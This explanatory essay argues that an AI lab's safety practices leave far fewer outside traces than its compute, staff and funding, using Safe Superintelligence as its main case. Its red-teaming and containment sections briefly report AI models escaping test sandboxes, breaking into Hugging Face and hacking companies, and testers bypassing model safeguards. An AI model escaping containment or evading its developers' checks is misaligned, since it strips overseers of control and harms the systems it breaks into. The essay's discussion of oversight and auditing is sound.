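# Why an AI lab's safety practices leave fewer external traces than its capabilities

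## What outsiders know about a lab that releases nothing

A frontier lab is a company that builds, or is trying to build, the most capable general AI models. Such models could do serious harm, through misuse or because they pursue aims nobody intended, so governments, investors and the public have reason to ask what a lab does to prevent it. These measures are the lab's safety practice, and they include the tests it runs on its models, the way it guards them, and its rules for stopping work when a test goes badly. Outsiders usually know little about these measures and tend to know much more about the lab's computers, employees and money.

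A public product gives outsiders a little evidence about a lab's safety practices, because anyone can try to make a chatbot misbehave and publish the result. Outsiders can't test Safe Superintelligence (SSI) this way. SSI has no product, and its founding plan was to release none until it had built a safe superintelligence (an AI that surpasses human ability).

### One product, and no date for it

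Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded SSI in June 2024, a month after Sutskever left OpenAI (Nolan, *Fortune*, 2025). Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI, served as its chief scientist, and nearly ousted its chief executive, Sam Altman. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) traces that quarrel to Sutskever's wish for slower and safer development. SSI's initial reputation for caution therefore came from its founder's past rather than from anything the company had done.

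Safe Superintelligence's founding announcement fits on one screen. *Ilya Sutskever created a new AGI startup* (harfe, 2024), a LessWrong post, reproduced the announcement on 19 June 2024, and the announcement's opening lines were still on the company's front page in August 2026. In the announcement, the company promises a single goal and a single product. It describes safety and capability as two technical problems that it works on "in tandem", and says it will raise capabilities as fast as it can "while making sure our safety always remains ahead". It also says its business model shields safety and security from short-term commercial pressure.

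SSI's claim depends on the word "ahead", which SSI does not explain. To keep safety ahead of capability, somebody must measure both, and somebody must notice if capability overtakes safety and have the power to slow the capability work when it does. SSI may have all of this in place, but its front page mentions no measure and no such person. The page links to a job application, the updates and a contact address, but not to a safety framework, a published document in which a lab states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

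Outsiders can at least roughly check the promise about commercial pressure. Globes reports an estimate that some of SSI's investors are pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, but it names no source, so the evidence is thin. This promise is the one part of the mission statement that depends on people outside the company, which is probably why outsiders can comment on it at all.

### Three short posts

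Apart from the mission statement, SSI's public record consists mainly of its updates page. In December 2025, Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025) held two entries. The first, from September 2024, is a single sentence announcing that the company had raised $1 billion and naming five investors. The second, from July 2025, reproduces a message telling staff and investors that Gross had left and that Sutskever was now chief executive and Levy president. A third entry, on a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, followed in late July 2026. The forecasting company FutureSearch checked the page in mid-November and recorded nothing newer in *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026).

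All three entries concern money, people or computing power, and none describes a safety procedure. Sutskever's July 2025 message comes closest to a statement about how the work is going. In it, he offers this reassurance: "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do."

The Nvidia deal produced more text than the other two events together, with the same balance between capabilities and safety. In their joint announcement (NVIDIA, 2026), the companies said that Nvidia's investment, with access to its new Vera Rubin systems, would raise SSI's computing power by an order of magnitude. They described SSI's research as a new direction towards "powerful and robustly aligned" AI, and mentioned that Nvidia had obtained rare access to it before investing. The announcement mentions safety only in the phrase "robustly aligned" and in its description of SSI's one product, "a safe superintelligence".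 Both phrases state an aim without explaining how the company pursues it. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes SSI's own post on X, which said that the research had reached the point of being worth scaling and that the money would multiply the company's computing power tenfold within twelve months. Levy added that deep learning happens when a small team operates a big computer, and that the computer had just got bigger.

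### What outsiders have pieced together

SSI has told the public very little, but a fair amount of information about it has become public. Its funding is the best example. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) lists three rounds: $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion; $2 billion in April 2025, at $32 billion; and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026, at an undisclosed valuation. Only the first figure, the $1 billion, comes from SSI's updates page. The company posted nothing there about the second round, but Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025) identified two of the backers through an unnamed source. The companies announced the third deal without its terms, and Seetharaman, a Reuters reporter, got the sum the same day from a person briefed on it.

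Sources disagree on the total. The three rounds add up to $8 billion, but Globes gives $7 billion including Nvidia's money. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, cites the data firm PitchBook for $7 billion *before* Nvidia's investment, which would put the total near $12 billion. FutureSearch warns that company profiles on the web contradict one another and that at least one of their totals is fabricated. Eight billion seems the safest figure because each part of it can be traced to a particular round, but it could be off by a few billion dollars in either direction.

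Outside estimates of SSI's headcount also vary. 智东西 found 33 people who listed SSI as their employer on LinkedIn in July 2026. A month later Globes put the staff at more than 50, and FutureSearch says roughly 50. The LinkedIn count is presumably low because employees of a secretive company may not list their employer.

The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's chips. The announcement of the tenfold increase in computing power does not give the starting figure.

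Outsiders can describe SSI as a company of about 50 people that has raised some $8 billion and has a large order of Nvidia hardware on the way. This public record doesn't show how many of those people work on safety or what would make them stop a training run.

### The release that did not come

In August 2026, SSI briefly seemed as if it might give outsiders something to examine. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in the company, said SSI would launch its first model that month. Globes reported his prediction on 26 August, along with a good deal of rumour. Some people claimed testers close to Sutskever already had the model. A researcher at the University of Toronto wrote that he had tried a model from an anonymous company and that it seemed to know everything he had written in 15 years. From this, unnamed experts inferred that SSI had found a way for a model to keep learning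 after training by changing its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as it reads.

The rumours also covered safety. The experts reasoned that if SSI had solved continuous learning, it must also have stopped such learning from weakening a model's restraints, so its model ought to be safer. Nobody claimed to have seen a safety test, and the same article concedes that it is far from certain SSI has built a safer model. The experts' conclusion deserves almost no weight because they inferred it from a guess about the design.

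According to FutureSearch, SSI released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in the 29 months to 14 November 2026. No release had been reported since then as of early December. In August, FutureSearch put the chance of SSI showing anything before the end of 2026 at 38%, but by November it had lowered that estimate to 5%. It gives a 42% chance that SSI will still have shown nothing by the end of 2028, which it considers the most likely outcome.

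The lab may not stay silent until it reaches superintelligence. FutureSearch notes that Sutskever said in late 2025 that even a "straight shot" at superintelligence could involve gradual deployment. If the lab does deploy gradually, outsiders, who now have no model to test, will eventually have one.

### Traces and disclosures

Information gets out of a lab in two ways. A *trace* is any evidence of an activity inside a lab that outsiders can observe without the lab's help. A *voluntary disclosure* is information that reaches outsiders only because the lab chose to release it. SSI's funding round of April 2025 left a trace, because the news came out even though SSI kept quiet. SSI's statement that safety remains ahead of capability is a voluntary disclosure, because the public knows of it only through SSI's website.

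Disclosures are harder to distinguish from traces when journalists rely on unnamed sources. A "person briefed on the deal" may be a banker talking without permission or somebody the company asked to talk. In the second case the report is a disclosure, but readers generally cannot tell it from a trace.

*Capability inputs* are the computing power, staff and money that go into making a model, such as the Vera Rubin systems that SSI will get from Nvidia. Outsiders can know about these inputs without knowing what the model can do. For example, the public knows roughly how much money SSI has raised, but not whether its best model is any good.

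*Safety practice*, the other side of the comparison, comes in four kinds.

- Alignment work is research and training meant to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend. Researchers might, for example, train a model to admit that it failed at a task instead of faking the result, and then check whether the habit survives on tasks it has not seen.
- Internal red-teaming is the deliberate attempt, by the lab's own people, to make a model or system fail or do harm, so that they can fix the faults. An employee who spends a week trying to talk a model into copying itself to another machine is red-teaming it.
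- Security discipline covers the everyday measures that keep models, code and research from theft or tampering. One such measure is a rule that no single employee can copy the model weights without a colleague's approval. It matters because whoever copies the weights has the model.
- Decision procedures are the rules and habits that settle who may delay, restrict or stop a model, and on what evidence. A lab has one if, say, the head of testing can halt a training run and the chief executive cannot restart it alone.

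A lab could publish a mission statement like SSI's whether it had excellent practices under all four headings or none at all. SSI might also object to separating safety from capability. If the two really advance in tandem, the same experiment may serve both, and the same computers certainly can. But that overlap makes safety work harder to assess from outside, because an outsider can see $5 billion in funding but can't tell how much of it will pay for alignment work.

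### How a trace arises

A trace requires an activity inside the lab, an effect of that activity outside the lab, and someone placed to observe the effect. In the Nvidia deal, the activity was SSI's preparation to scale up its research. SSI could decline to publish the price, but it needed a seller for the computers, so its preparation led to negotiations, a transfer of money, and a commitment of hardware. A deal of this size passes through many hands, and one of the people who knew about it talked.

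By contrast, a red-teaming exercise at SSI might involve four employees spending a month trying to make an unreleased model deceive them. They would use machines the company already has and write up their findings in an internal document, and their colleagues would then retrain the model. This may be the most important thing the company does that year, but it has no effect outside the building, so even well-placed outsiders have nothing to observe.

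A trace can meet all three conditions and still not reach the public. Google supplied SSI's earlier chips, so it could presumably tell how much computing the company used. That is an effect outside the lab, with an observer, but a supplier has strong reasons to keep its customer's figures private.

A lab's safety practices sometimes become visible because something goes wrong. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was internally testing two models, one of them unreleased, in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them away from other systems. The models found weaknesses in the sandbox, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The public learned of this test because its containment failed. Outsiders can learn from such accidents, but they are a skewed sample of what labs do, since a lab whose containment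 always works would never become visible in this way.

These cases suggest that capability inputs leave traces outside a lab because the lab has to get chips, people and money from somewhere, whereas safety practice mostly becomes visible only when the lab chooses to show it or an accident exposes it. This claim covers only the inputs, since capability research itself can be hard to see. Sutskever's ideas are as well hidden as any safety test SSI may run. The claim also doesn't imply that labs hide their safety work on purpose. The four red-teamers in the example weren't concealing anything, but they didn't need anyone outside the lab. The claim would be weaker if routine safety work turned out to need outsiders, as training a model needs a supplier of chips.

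## How computing power, staff and money become visible

Almost every frontier lab gets its chips from another company, and many also rent the buildings that house them. A lab needs a chipmaker, a builder or landlord, a local authority and a power supplier to turn a chip order into a working data centre. Each of these keeps or publishes records for its own reasons, and the lab has little control over most of those records.

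### From the chip order to the power supply

A chipmaker learns of a lab's big order before the public does, and often wants to publicize it because it suggests to shareholders that demand will last. In March 2026 Nvidia announced a multiyear partnership with Thinking Machines Lab, a startup about a year old whose chief executive, Mira Murati, used to be OpenAI's chief technology officer. The lab will deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, with a target date of early 2027. Nvidia also said it had made a "significant investment" in the company.

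The industry describes the size of a data centre by its electrical power, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* described a gigawatt as a threshold that only the largest labs had approached. By then Thinking Machines had released one product, Tinker, a tool for customising AI models, and had said little about when its own frontier models would come. Outsiders learned from the Nvidia deal how big the lab meant to be and roughly how soon, although neither company would give the size of Nvidia's stake.

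Thinking Machines put its name to the announcement, so the disclosure was technically voluntary. But Nvidia had its own reasons to publish, and a young lab that depends on Nvidia for both chips and money is probably in a weak position to insist on secrecy. The announcement is evidence only of a plan, because the machines had not yet arrived.

SSI's deal with Nvidia four months later was for ten times the computing power, with no figure given in gigawatts. FutureSearch relied mostly on that deal to forecast that SSI will have about 0.29 gigawatts in 2028. That would put it second among six "neolabs", the forecasters' word for billion-dollar startups founded by researchers who left the big labs.

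The law sometimes requires a supplier to publish a customer's figures. When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public in May 2026, it had to describe its important contracts to prospective buyers, including one with Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, after a cheaper first two months. Either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so the $45 billion is closer to an upper limit than a fixed obligation. Still, SpaceX's disclosure made a large item in Anthropic's budget public.

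Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, explains in its *Methodology* how it uses local government records to find and measure data centres. Data centre builders normally need an air quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute the air. The permit application often includes blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of buildings, and many local governments publish it online. Officials collect these details to protect the neighbours' air, whether or not they are interested in AI.

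A data centre's power supply can also be visible from outside, especially when a company doesn't wait for a grid connection. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, set up gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its data centres across the state line in Memphis. In April 2026 the NAACP and two environmental law groups sued, alleging that xAI was running turbines without permits. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that the plaintiffs believed there were 33 turbines, that the state regulator later confirmed 46, and that Cleanview itself counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. The counts may differ partly because more turbines kept arriving. The lawsuit also led xAI to disclose how much it depends on the turbines, which it would probably not have volunteered. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, xAI answered that its data centres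 "cannot currently function" without them.

Finally, anyone who can pay for a satellite image can look at the site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model of data centres to companies for forecasting and business intelligence, while Epoch AI publishes its work.

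### How Epoch AI measures a data centre

Epoch's method depends on heat. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a modern AI data centre makes so much of it that the cooling equipment usually sits outdoors, on the roof or around the walls, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch's analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate what each unit can remove from a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then calculate:

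IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity used only by the computing equipment. The overhead accounts for the heat that power supplies and lights also give off. At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit for the site converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

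The analysts work out the number of chips from the site's power, since the makers publish how much electricity each chip draws. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would match the site's performance.

Epoch AI combined evidence from several sources to estimate the capacity of the data centre in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 103 megawatts of IT power for each of the site's eight buildings, a figure that Crusoe, the site's developer, had reported. A building has about 50,000 chips, each equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s, for a total of 127,000 H100-equivalents. The eight buildings together come to 824 megawatts of IT power and slightly over a million H100-equivalents. Epoch had six separate sources for a building's total power, which includes cooling and other overheads.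 Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

The analysts found it harder to tell when each building began to run. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above in March 2026, but had fewer cars outside than the two buildings already in use. Epoch had dated their start to 1 April. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were in operation, two buildings' worth, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the group moved the date to late May. In September, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts, which is exactly 103 megawatts per building.

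Epoch estimated that the last two buildings started on 1 November. Building 8 looked in March the way Building 3 had looked the previous September, so Epoch assumed it would also need seven months to get ready. But that estimate still uses the old April date for Building 3. Using the corrected date in May moves the estimate to late November, so the full 824 megawatts probably came a few weeks later than Epoch's timeline shows.

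Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Without other evidence, a site it put at 824 megawatts could plausibly have anywhere from about 590 to 1,150. The margin for Abilene must be much narrower, because Oracle has confirmed three quarters of the total. The cooling model on its own is less reliable. Product specifications suggest it could be off by a factor of two, though where Epoch could compare its estimates with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. The analysts can also misread pictures, as when they mistook the type of cooling units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognised as absurd for a building of that size.

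Despite these errors, the estimates are accurate enough for many purposes, including detecting exaggerated claims. Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, but 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch's satellite image showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site close to Musk's figure by June 2026, at 946 megawatts of IT power, based on a comparison of the chip counts in SpaceX's share filing with the cooling units and turbines visible from above.

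The method also works in China, though with less help from documents. At Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one building had its cooling towers in March 2026 but gave off no visible vapour and still had a crane over it, so the analysts judged it was not yet running at full capacity. In May they saw cars parked out front and the coloured blur that turning fans leave in a satellite image, and counted the building as operational. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses such evidence to estimate the site's capacity at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents as of August.

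These methods work best for companies that occupy whole buildings. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Even at a site it has measured well, it often can't tell who uses the chips, because rental agreements tend to be secret. A lab of 50 people that rents part of another company's data centre has no cooling towers of its own to count. The public therefore relies far more on suppliers and investors than on satellites for information about SSI.

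### Staff who have names and careers

Employees bring a public record with them. Researchers who worked at a university or a more open lab have usually published papers there under their own names, and those papers stay online after they move. Employees also control their own LinkedIn profiles, and have a reason to keep them current whatever their company prefers, because the profiles help them find their next job.

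A company can try to make its staff less visible. In March 2025 Israel Hayom (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that SSI discouraged its staff, then about 20 people, from mentioning it on their LinkedIn profiles. CTech found almost no trace of the company on LinkedIn and no sign on its Tel Aviv office, though some employees do list SSI on their profiles. A lab has more control over papers, because it can stop its researchers from publishing new ones. Outsiders can then see what an SSI researcher worked on before joining but not what they have done since.

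When well-known researchers move, rival labs are a better source than profiles, because the lab that hires them wants to announce it and the lab that loses them can't prevent that. In January 2026 Murati announced that Thinking Machines had parted ways with its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. Less than an hour later, according to Axios, an OpenAI executive announced that Zoph was returning to OpenAI with Luke Metz, another of the startup's founders.

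Something similar happened on a smaller scale at Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In its message about Daniel Gross's departure, the company said that his time there had been "winding down" and wished him well in his next endeavour, without mentioning that he was joining Meta's superintelligence lab. According to FutureSearch, Meta had reportedly tried to buy SSI first, and Sutskever did mention rumours of would-be buyers in his message.

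Outsiders get a lopsided picture of staff in this way, hearing mainly about founders and famous researchers, and more reliably about departures than arrivals. They often need an insider to learn the size of the whole workforce. Axios reported that Thinking Machines had about 120 employees in March 2026, up from about 30 a year earlier, based on a source close to the company. The source added that the company was hiring more people from top labs than it was losing to rivals. The headcount is probably about right, but the source may well have been trying to make the departures seem less damaging.

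### Investors who talk

A company raising money must describe its plans to more investors than will invest, and those who decline have little reason to keep the plans secret. News of a funding round therefore tends to leak before the round closes. In February 2025, SSI was raising more than $1 billion at a valuation above $30 billion, according to Nolan, who cited Bloomberg. SSI closed the round in April, raising $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, close to the leaked figure.

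Investors who do buy in have a different motive. A fund that owns part of a company gains when others think highly of that company, and being known as an early backer helps the fund attract money and founders. Investors are therefore a fairly good source on the amounts and dates of funding, which others involved in the deal can contradict, but a poor one on how well the research is going. Gavin Baker, who predicted SSI's August launch on a podcast, was one of these investors.

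American securities law also makes some fundraising public. A private company that sells shares commonly relies on exemptions called Regulation D, and it must then send the Securities and Exchange Commission a short notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. The commission publishes these notices, which list the company's directors and executives and the amount sold, but contain no valuation and almost nothing about how the company will spend the money. Some startups avoid the form by relying on a different exemption. Lawmakers wrote the rule to protect investors from fraud, so the form covers fundraising, and a lab could complete it correctly without describing any of its research.

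Evidence about money can overlap with evidence about computing power more than it seems to. Globes suggests that SSI will probably pay back Nvidia's $5 billion by buying Nvidia's processors. If so, reports of the investment and of the tenfold increase in computing power largely describe the same thing.

### Why scale is a poor guide to ability

A list of labs by computing power, staff and money would show which ones have the resources for a very large training run. The more the labs' methods have in common, the better the list would also rank their models. If every lab used the same methods, the one with the most chips would usually have the best model, and outsiders could judge capabilities fairly well from satellite images.

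Sutskever thinks that recipe is becoming less effective. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, summarised in 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and argued that the field is now returning to research. He expects more data and computing power to keep bringing progress, but seldom the fundamental leaps of the past decade. He said one of the deepest problems is that models generalise far worse than people, meaning that they carry over less of what they learn to new situations. If he is right, the main difference between a good model and a mediocre one will be an idea. A lab can develop an idea without applying for a building permit, and can order its chips without explaining the idea to anyone who would publish it.

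The rumours about SSI's unreleased model in August 2026 show how little outsiders can infer from a lab's known inputs. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just received access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name it. Others concluded within hours that it was SSI's, and 机器之心 found this plausible because the firm is one of SSI's investors. But Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in other AI labs, including Thinking Machines, so its investment in SSI didn't establish whose model it was. The commentator Andrew Curran then mentioned a breakthrough in continual learning at a lab outside the top rank, but warned that he was relying on unverified rumours.

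Guesses about the model conflicted. The article in Globes described one that would rival the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant quoted in the article, expected a lean model that needs little computing power and serves its own niche, although he thought that learning from each user might eventually bring it up to the level of the strongest models. Other experts had inferred that the model would be safer, but he saw no proof of this and warned that constant learning might change its nature in unexpected ways. Guesses about timing also differed. Testers were rumoured to have the model already, but FutureSearch, writing in November, took the Nvidia deal as a sign that SSI was only beginning a long series of training runs and considered a release in 2027 far more plausible.

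The people guessing about SSI's work could all look up its funding, approximate headcount and order for Nvidia hardware, but these facts fit nearly every guess, and the guesses remain untested. The hardware order doesn't rule out a lean model, because a lab can use a great deal of computing power to develop a model that needs little to run.

Until a lab releases its best model, what that model can do is about as well hidden as the lab's safety tests. During that period, the difference in visibility is between the lab's inputs (computing power, staff and money) and its safety practices. A release would change this quickly, because people outside the lab could give the model and its rivals the same problems and compare the answers without knowing how the model works or what it cost.

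Outsiders can also learn about a model's capabilities indirectly, though less precisely. FutureSearch expects SSI to reach a frontier-class model around April 2031 without having shown the public anything along the way. It thinks outsiders would then find out through leaks and expert assessments, as they did with Anthropic's Mythos before its release. They would have to rely on these accounts of how good the model is, since they couldn't test it themselves.

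## Why safety work produces so little outside evidence

Suppose a lab has 10,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, and moves 20% of them from capability research to safety research. It already owns those 2,000 chips, so it doesn't need to order any. Both kinds of experiment use about the same amount of electricity, so the lab's accelerators and their cooling still draw about 14 megawatts in total. If the researchers move with the chips, the payroll stays the same too, and someone who read every bill the lab paid that month would not notice the change.

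If the lab doubles its cluster instead, all of these figures change. It has to order another 10,000 accelerators, find a building for them and another 14 megawatts of power, and pay more people to install and run them. The chipmaker and the power company learn of the expansion because they have to supply the chips and electricity, and anyone with a satellite image can count the new cooling units.

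Moving the chips to safety work might reduce power use slightly, because safety experiments may keep them less busy. If the 2,000 chips drew half their usual power, the site's use would fall from 14 megawatts to 12.6, a drop of 10%. Epoch AI's estimates can easily be off by more than that, and the number of cooling units on the roof doesn't change with how hard the chips are working. The power company's meter would register the drop, but a crashed training run could cause the same reading. A lab could also take the chips back before a launch without anyone outside noticing, so nobody could have checked OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power by watching its data centres.

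A lab can work out how much of its computing power goes to safety research, because its software logs which job ran on which chip. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors read such records, but they warn that accounting for computing power is technically hard and that auditors doing a lighter review will probably have to take the lab's figures on trust. Somebody also has to decide which jobs count as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more exactly can make it both safer and easier to sell, so a lab could count the hours as either safety research or product development.

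### Alignment work

Alignment researchers need chips, data and a model to experiment on. They produce a changed training method, an internal write-up and, if the work succeeds, a better-behaved model. Capability researchers use the same inputs and produce similar outputs, so even an outsider who saw all of them would struggle to tell the two groups apart.

For one part of safety work, labs sometimes pay outside contractors to compare a model's answers, then train the model towards the answers the contractors preferred. These contractors know what the lab asked them to judge and could in principle talk about it. But they usually rate answers for accuracy and usefulness as well as harmlessness, so a rating contract is weak evidence that a lab is doing alignment work. Labs also increasingly use models to rate answers, which leaves fewer people who could talk.

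Once a lab releases a model, anyone can see how it behaves, so alignment work can have a visible effect, but it is still hard to tell what caused good behaviour. A chatbot may refuse to help with a weapon because its training worked, or because a separate filter caught the request before the model could answer. An ordinary user can't switch the filter off to find out. For this reason, even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would let auditors turn such filters on and off.

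SSI's alignment work can't have this effect while it has no released model. The public will learn about the work only if SSI publishes it or somebody inside talks.

### Internal red-teaming

A lab can red-team its models using only its own staff, or it can involve outsiders, who then know the testing took place. It can hire external testers, pay bounties to members of the public who find faults, or run a human uplift trial, in which some volunteers attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others attempt it without.

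According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, none had run an uplift trial on the flagship models it examined. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has, and the few with deeper access usually work under confidential contracts. A lab's system card, the document that describes a new model and its tests, sometimes mentions outside evaluators without naming them, so readers can't ask them what they saw.

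Outsiders can also red-team a model once it is public. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compared the safeguards on four released models. The testers measured what it would cost an attacker to get each model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. They got past the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood their attempts. These results are useful evidence about the safeguards but reveal less about the work behind them. A company whose model breaks for $300 may have missed the weakness, or may have found it and released the model anyway.

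Outsiders also learn about internal tests when containment fails, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Counting such escapes is a poor way to rank labs, because a lab that never tests its models for hacking ability can't have an escape during such a test, and so would rank above a lab that tests often and occasionally fails to contain a model.

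Testing before release also comes too late to cover internal deployment, a lab's use of a model within the company. OpenAI is the only company that told the Future of Life Institute how its external testing relates to internal deployment, and it said the testing was complete only after a period of broad internal use. A lab like SSI may use a model internally for years without releasing it, so it may never reach the point where other labs bring in outside testers.

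### Security discipline

Security work takes staff and equipment, and everyone else at the lab must ask permission for things they used to do freely. If it succeeds, fewer people can copy the model weights, and the lab has a log of blocked attempts.

A lab can buy monitoring software for its safety work from outside suppliers and hire penetration testers, who try to break into its systems so that it can fix the weak points. But these suppliers would soon lose customers if they revealed their secrets. A purchase is also weak evidence of safe practice, because a lab can buy good monitoring software and ignore the alerts.

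Outsiders can probe a lab's public service, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can protect that service well while leaving its stored weights or training machines comparatively exposed. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the public version's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier AI companies that have had research secrets stolen, and think there are probably many similar cases that the public doesn't know about.

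Security failures can leave as little public evidence as successes. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so the lab may not notice the theft. The thief has every reason to stay silent, and a lab that has just discovered the theft often has reason to stay silent too. A clean public record is therefore weaker evidence about a lab's security than about an airline's maintenance, because an aircraft crash is hard to hide.

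### Decision procedures

A rule about who may stop a training run costs almost nothing and requires no supplier. It takes a few meetings to write and a few more to apply, and it results in a memo, a delay or a changed plan.

Outsiders can notice a delayed release if the company had announced a date, but they can't easily tell whether it found a danger, ran short of chips or discovered an embarrassing bug. SSI has not announced a release date, so a delay there would not be visible. If its head of testing stopped a training run, another team would presumably be using the chips by the end of the day, so the company's electricity use would not reveal the stop.

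An on-time release doesn't show the public whether the safety team was satisfied or overruled. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies may press their safety teams to narrow the scope of a review or sign off early to meet a deadline. In the more thorough audits they propose, auditors would read release checklists and records of escalated concerns, then interview staff to find out whether people follow the written procedure.

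Even these records can't show whether people will follow a decision procedure when stopping would cost the company billions of dollars, which may be the most important question about the procedure. Until a lab has faced that choice, its own chief executive can only guess what people there would do.

### When success means that nothing happens

All four kinds of safety practice are meant to prevent harm. When they work, no harm occurs, but a careless organisation can also go years without a disaster. BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, is a well-documented case of people misreading such a record.

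BP's Texas City refinery exploded on 23 March 2005, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, workers restarting a processing unit had pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The gauge showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling. Liquid then shot out of a stack, evaporated and caught fire, probably when a diesel pickup truck backfired nearby.

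Until then, the refinery's most prominent safety figures had looked good. In July 2004, its managers told a visiting BP executive that they had achieved their "best ever" injury rate. But the injury rate mostly measures personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls that usually hurt one worker at a time. Explosions fall under process safety, which covers leaks, corrosion, faulty instruments and other conditions that can lead to a major accident. Incidents in which the refinery lost containment of its materials rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In March 2004, a ruptured pipe had caused a fire that cost $30 million.

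Like the managers, the outside inspectors looked at injury rates. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, concentrated on sites where those rates were high, and the CSB concluded that this drew attention away from rarer catastrophes. OSHA had inspected Texas City several times, mostly after deaths, without recognising that a disaster was likely. After the explosion, it found 301 wilful violations and fined BP $21 million.

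BP also commissioned a review of all five of its US refineries, led by former secretary of state James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. The panel also warned that a long period without an accident doesn't show that all is well and may make people complacent. It left the cause of the explosion to the CSB, but found serious weaknesses in process safety at every refinery, including the four not involved in the explosion.

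An AI lab can easily make the same mistake. Failures of a public chatbot, like minor injuries, are frequent and easy to count, so they make a convenient measure. But a low failure rate would be little protection against the theft of a model's weights or a model that deceives its developers, which would be rarer and much more serious. The comparison is imperfect because refinery engineers already knew that leaks were a warning sign, whereas AI researchers have no equally well-tested list of what to count.

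Texas City had plenty of evidence of danger, but most of it was inside the company. A 2002 study had warned BP's managers of the potential for a major accident. Consultants surveyed the staff in late 2004 and found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". A member of the public would have learned more about the refinery's safety from those documents than from years of injury statistics.

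### Good reasons for secrecy, and weak rewards for proof

AI labs have internal documents of this kind too, and some good reasons not to publish them. A detailed account of how a model helped a tester design a biological weapon would help other people design one. A description of a lab's safeguards can help an attacker get around them. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law, trade secrets and export controls limit what a company may share, and that some documents need an expert to interpret.

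SSI may have a further reason for secrecy. It says it develops safety and capability together, so a full description of its alignment method could reveal how its models work, which may be the company's most valuable asset. But this wouldn't justify keeping everything secret, because SSI could say who has the authority to stop a training run without helping a competitor build a model.

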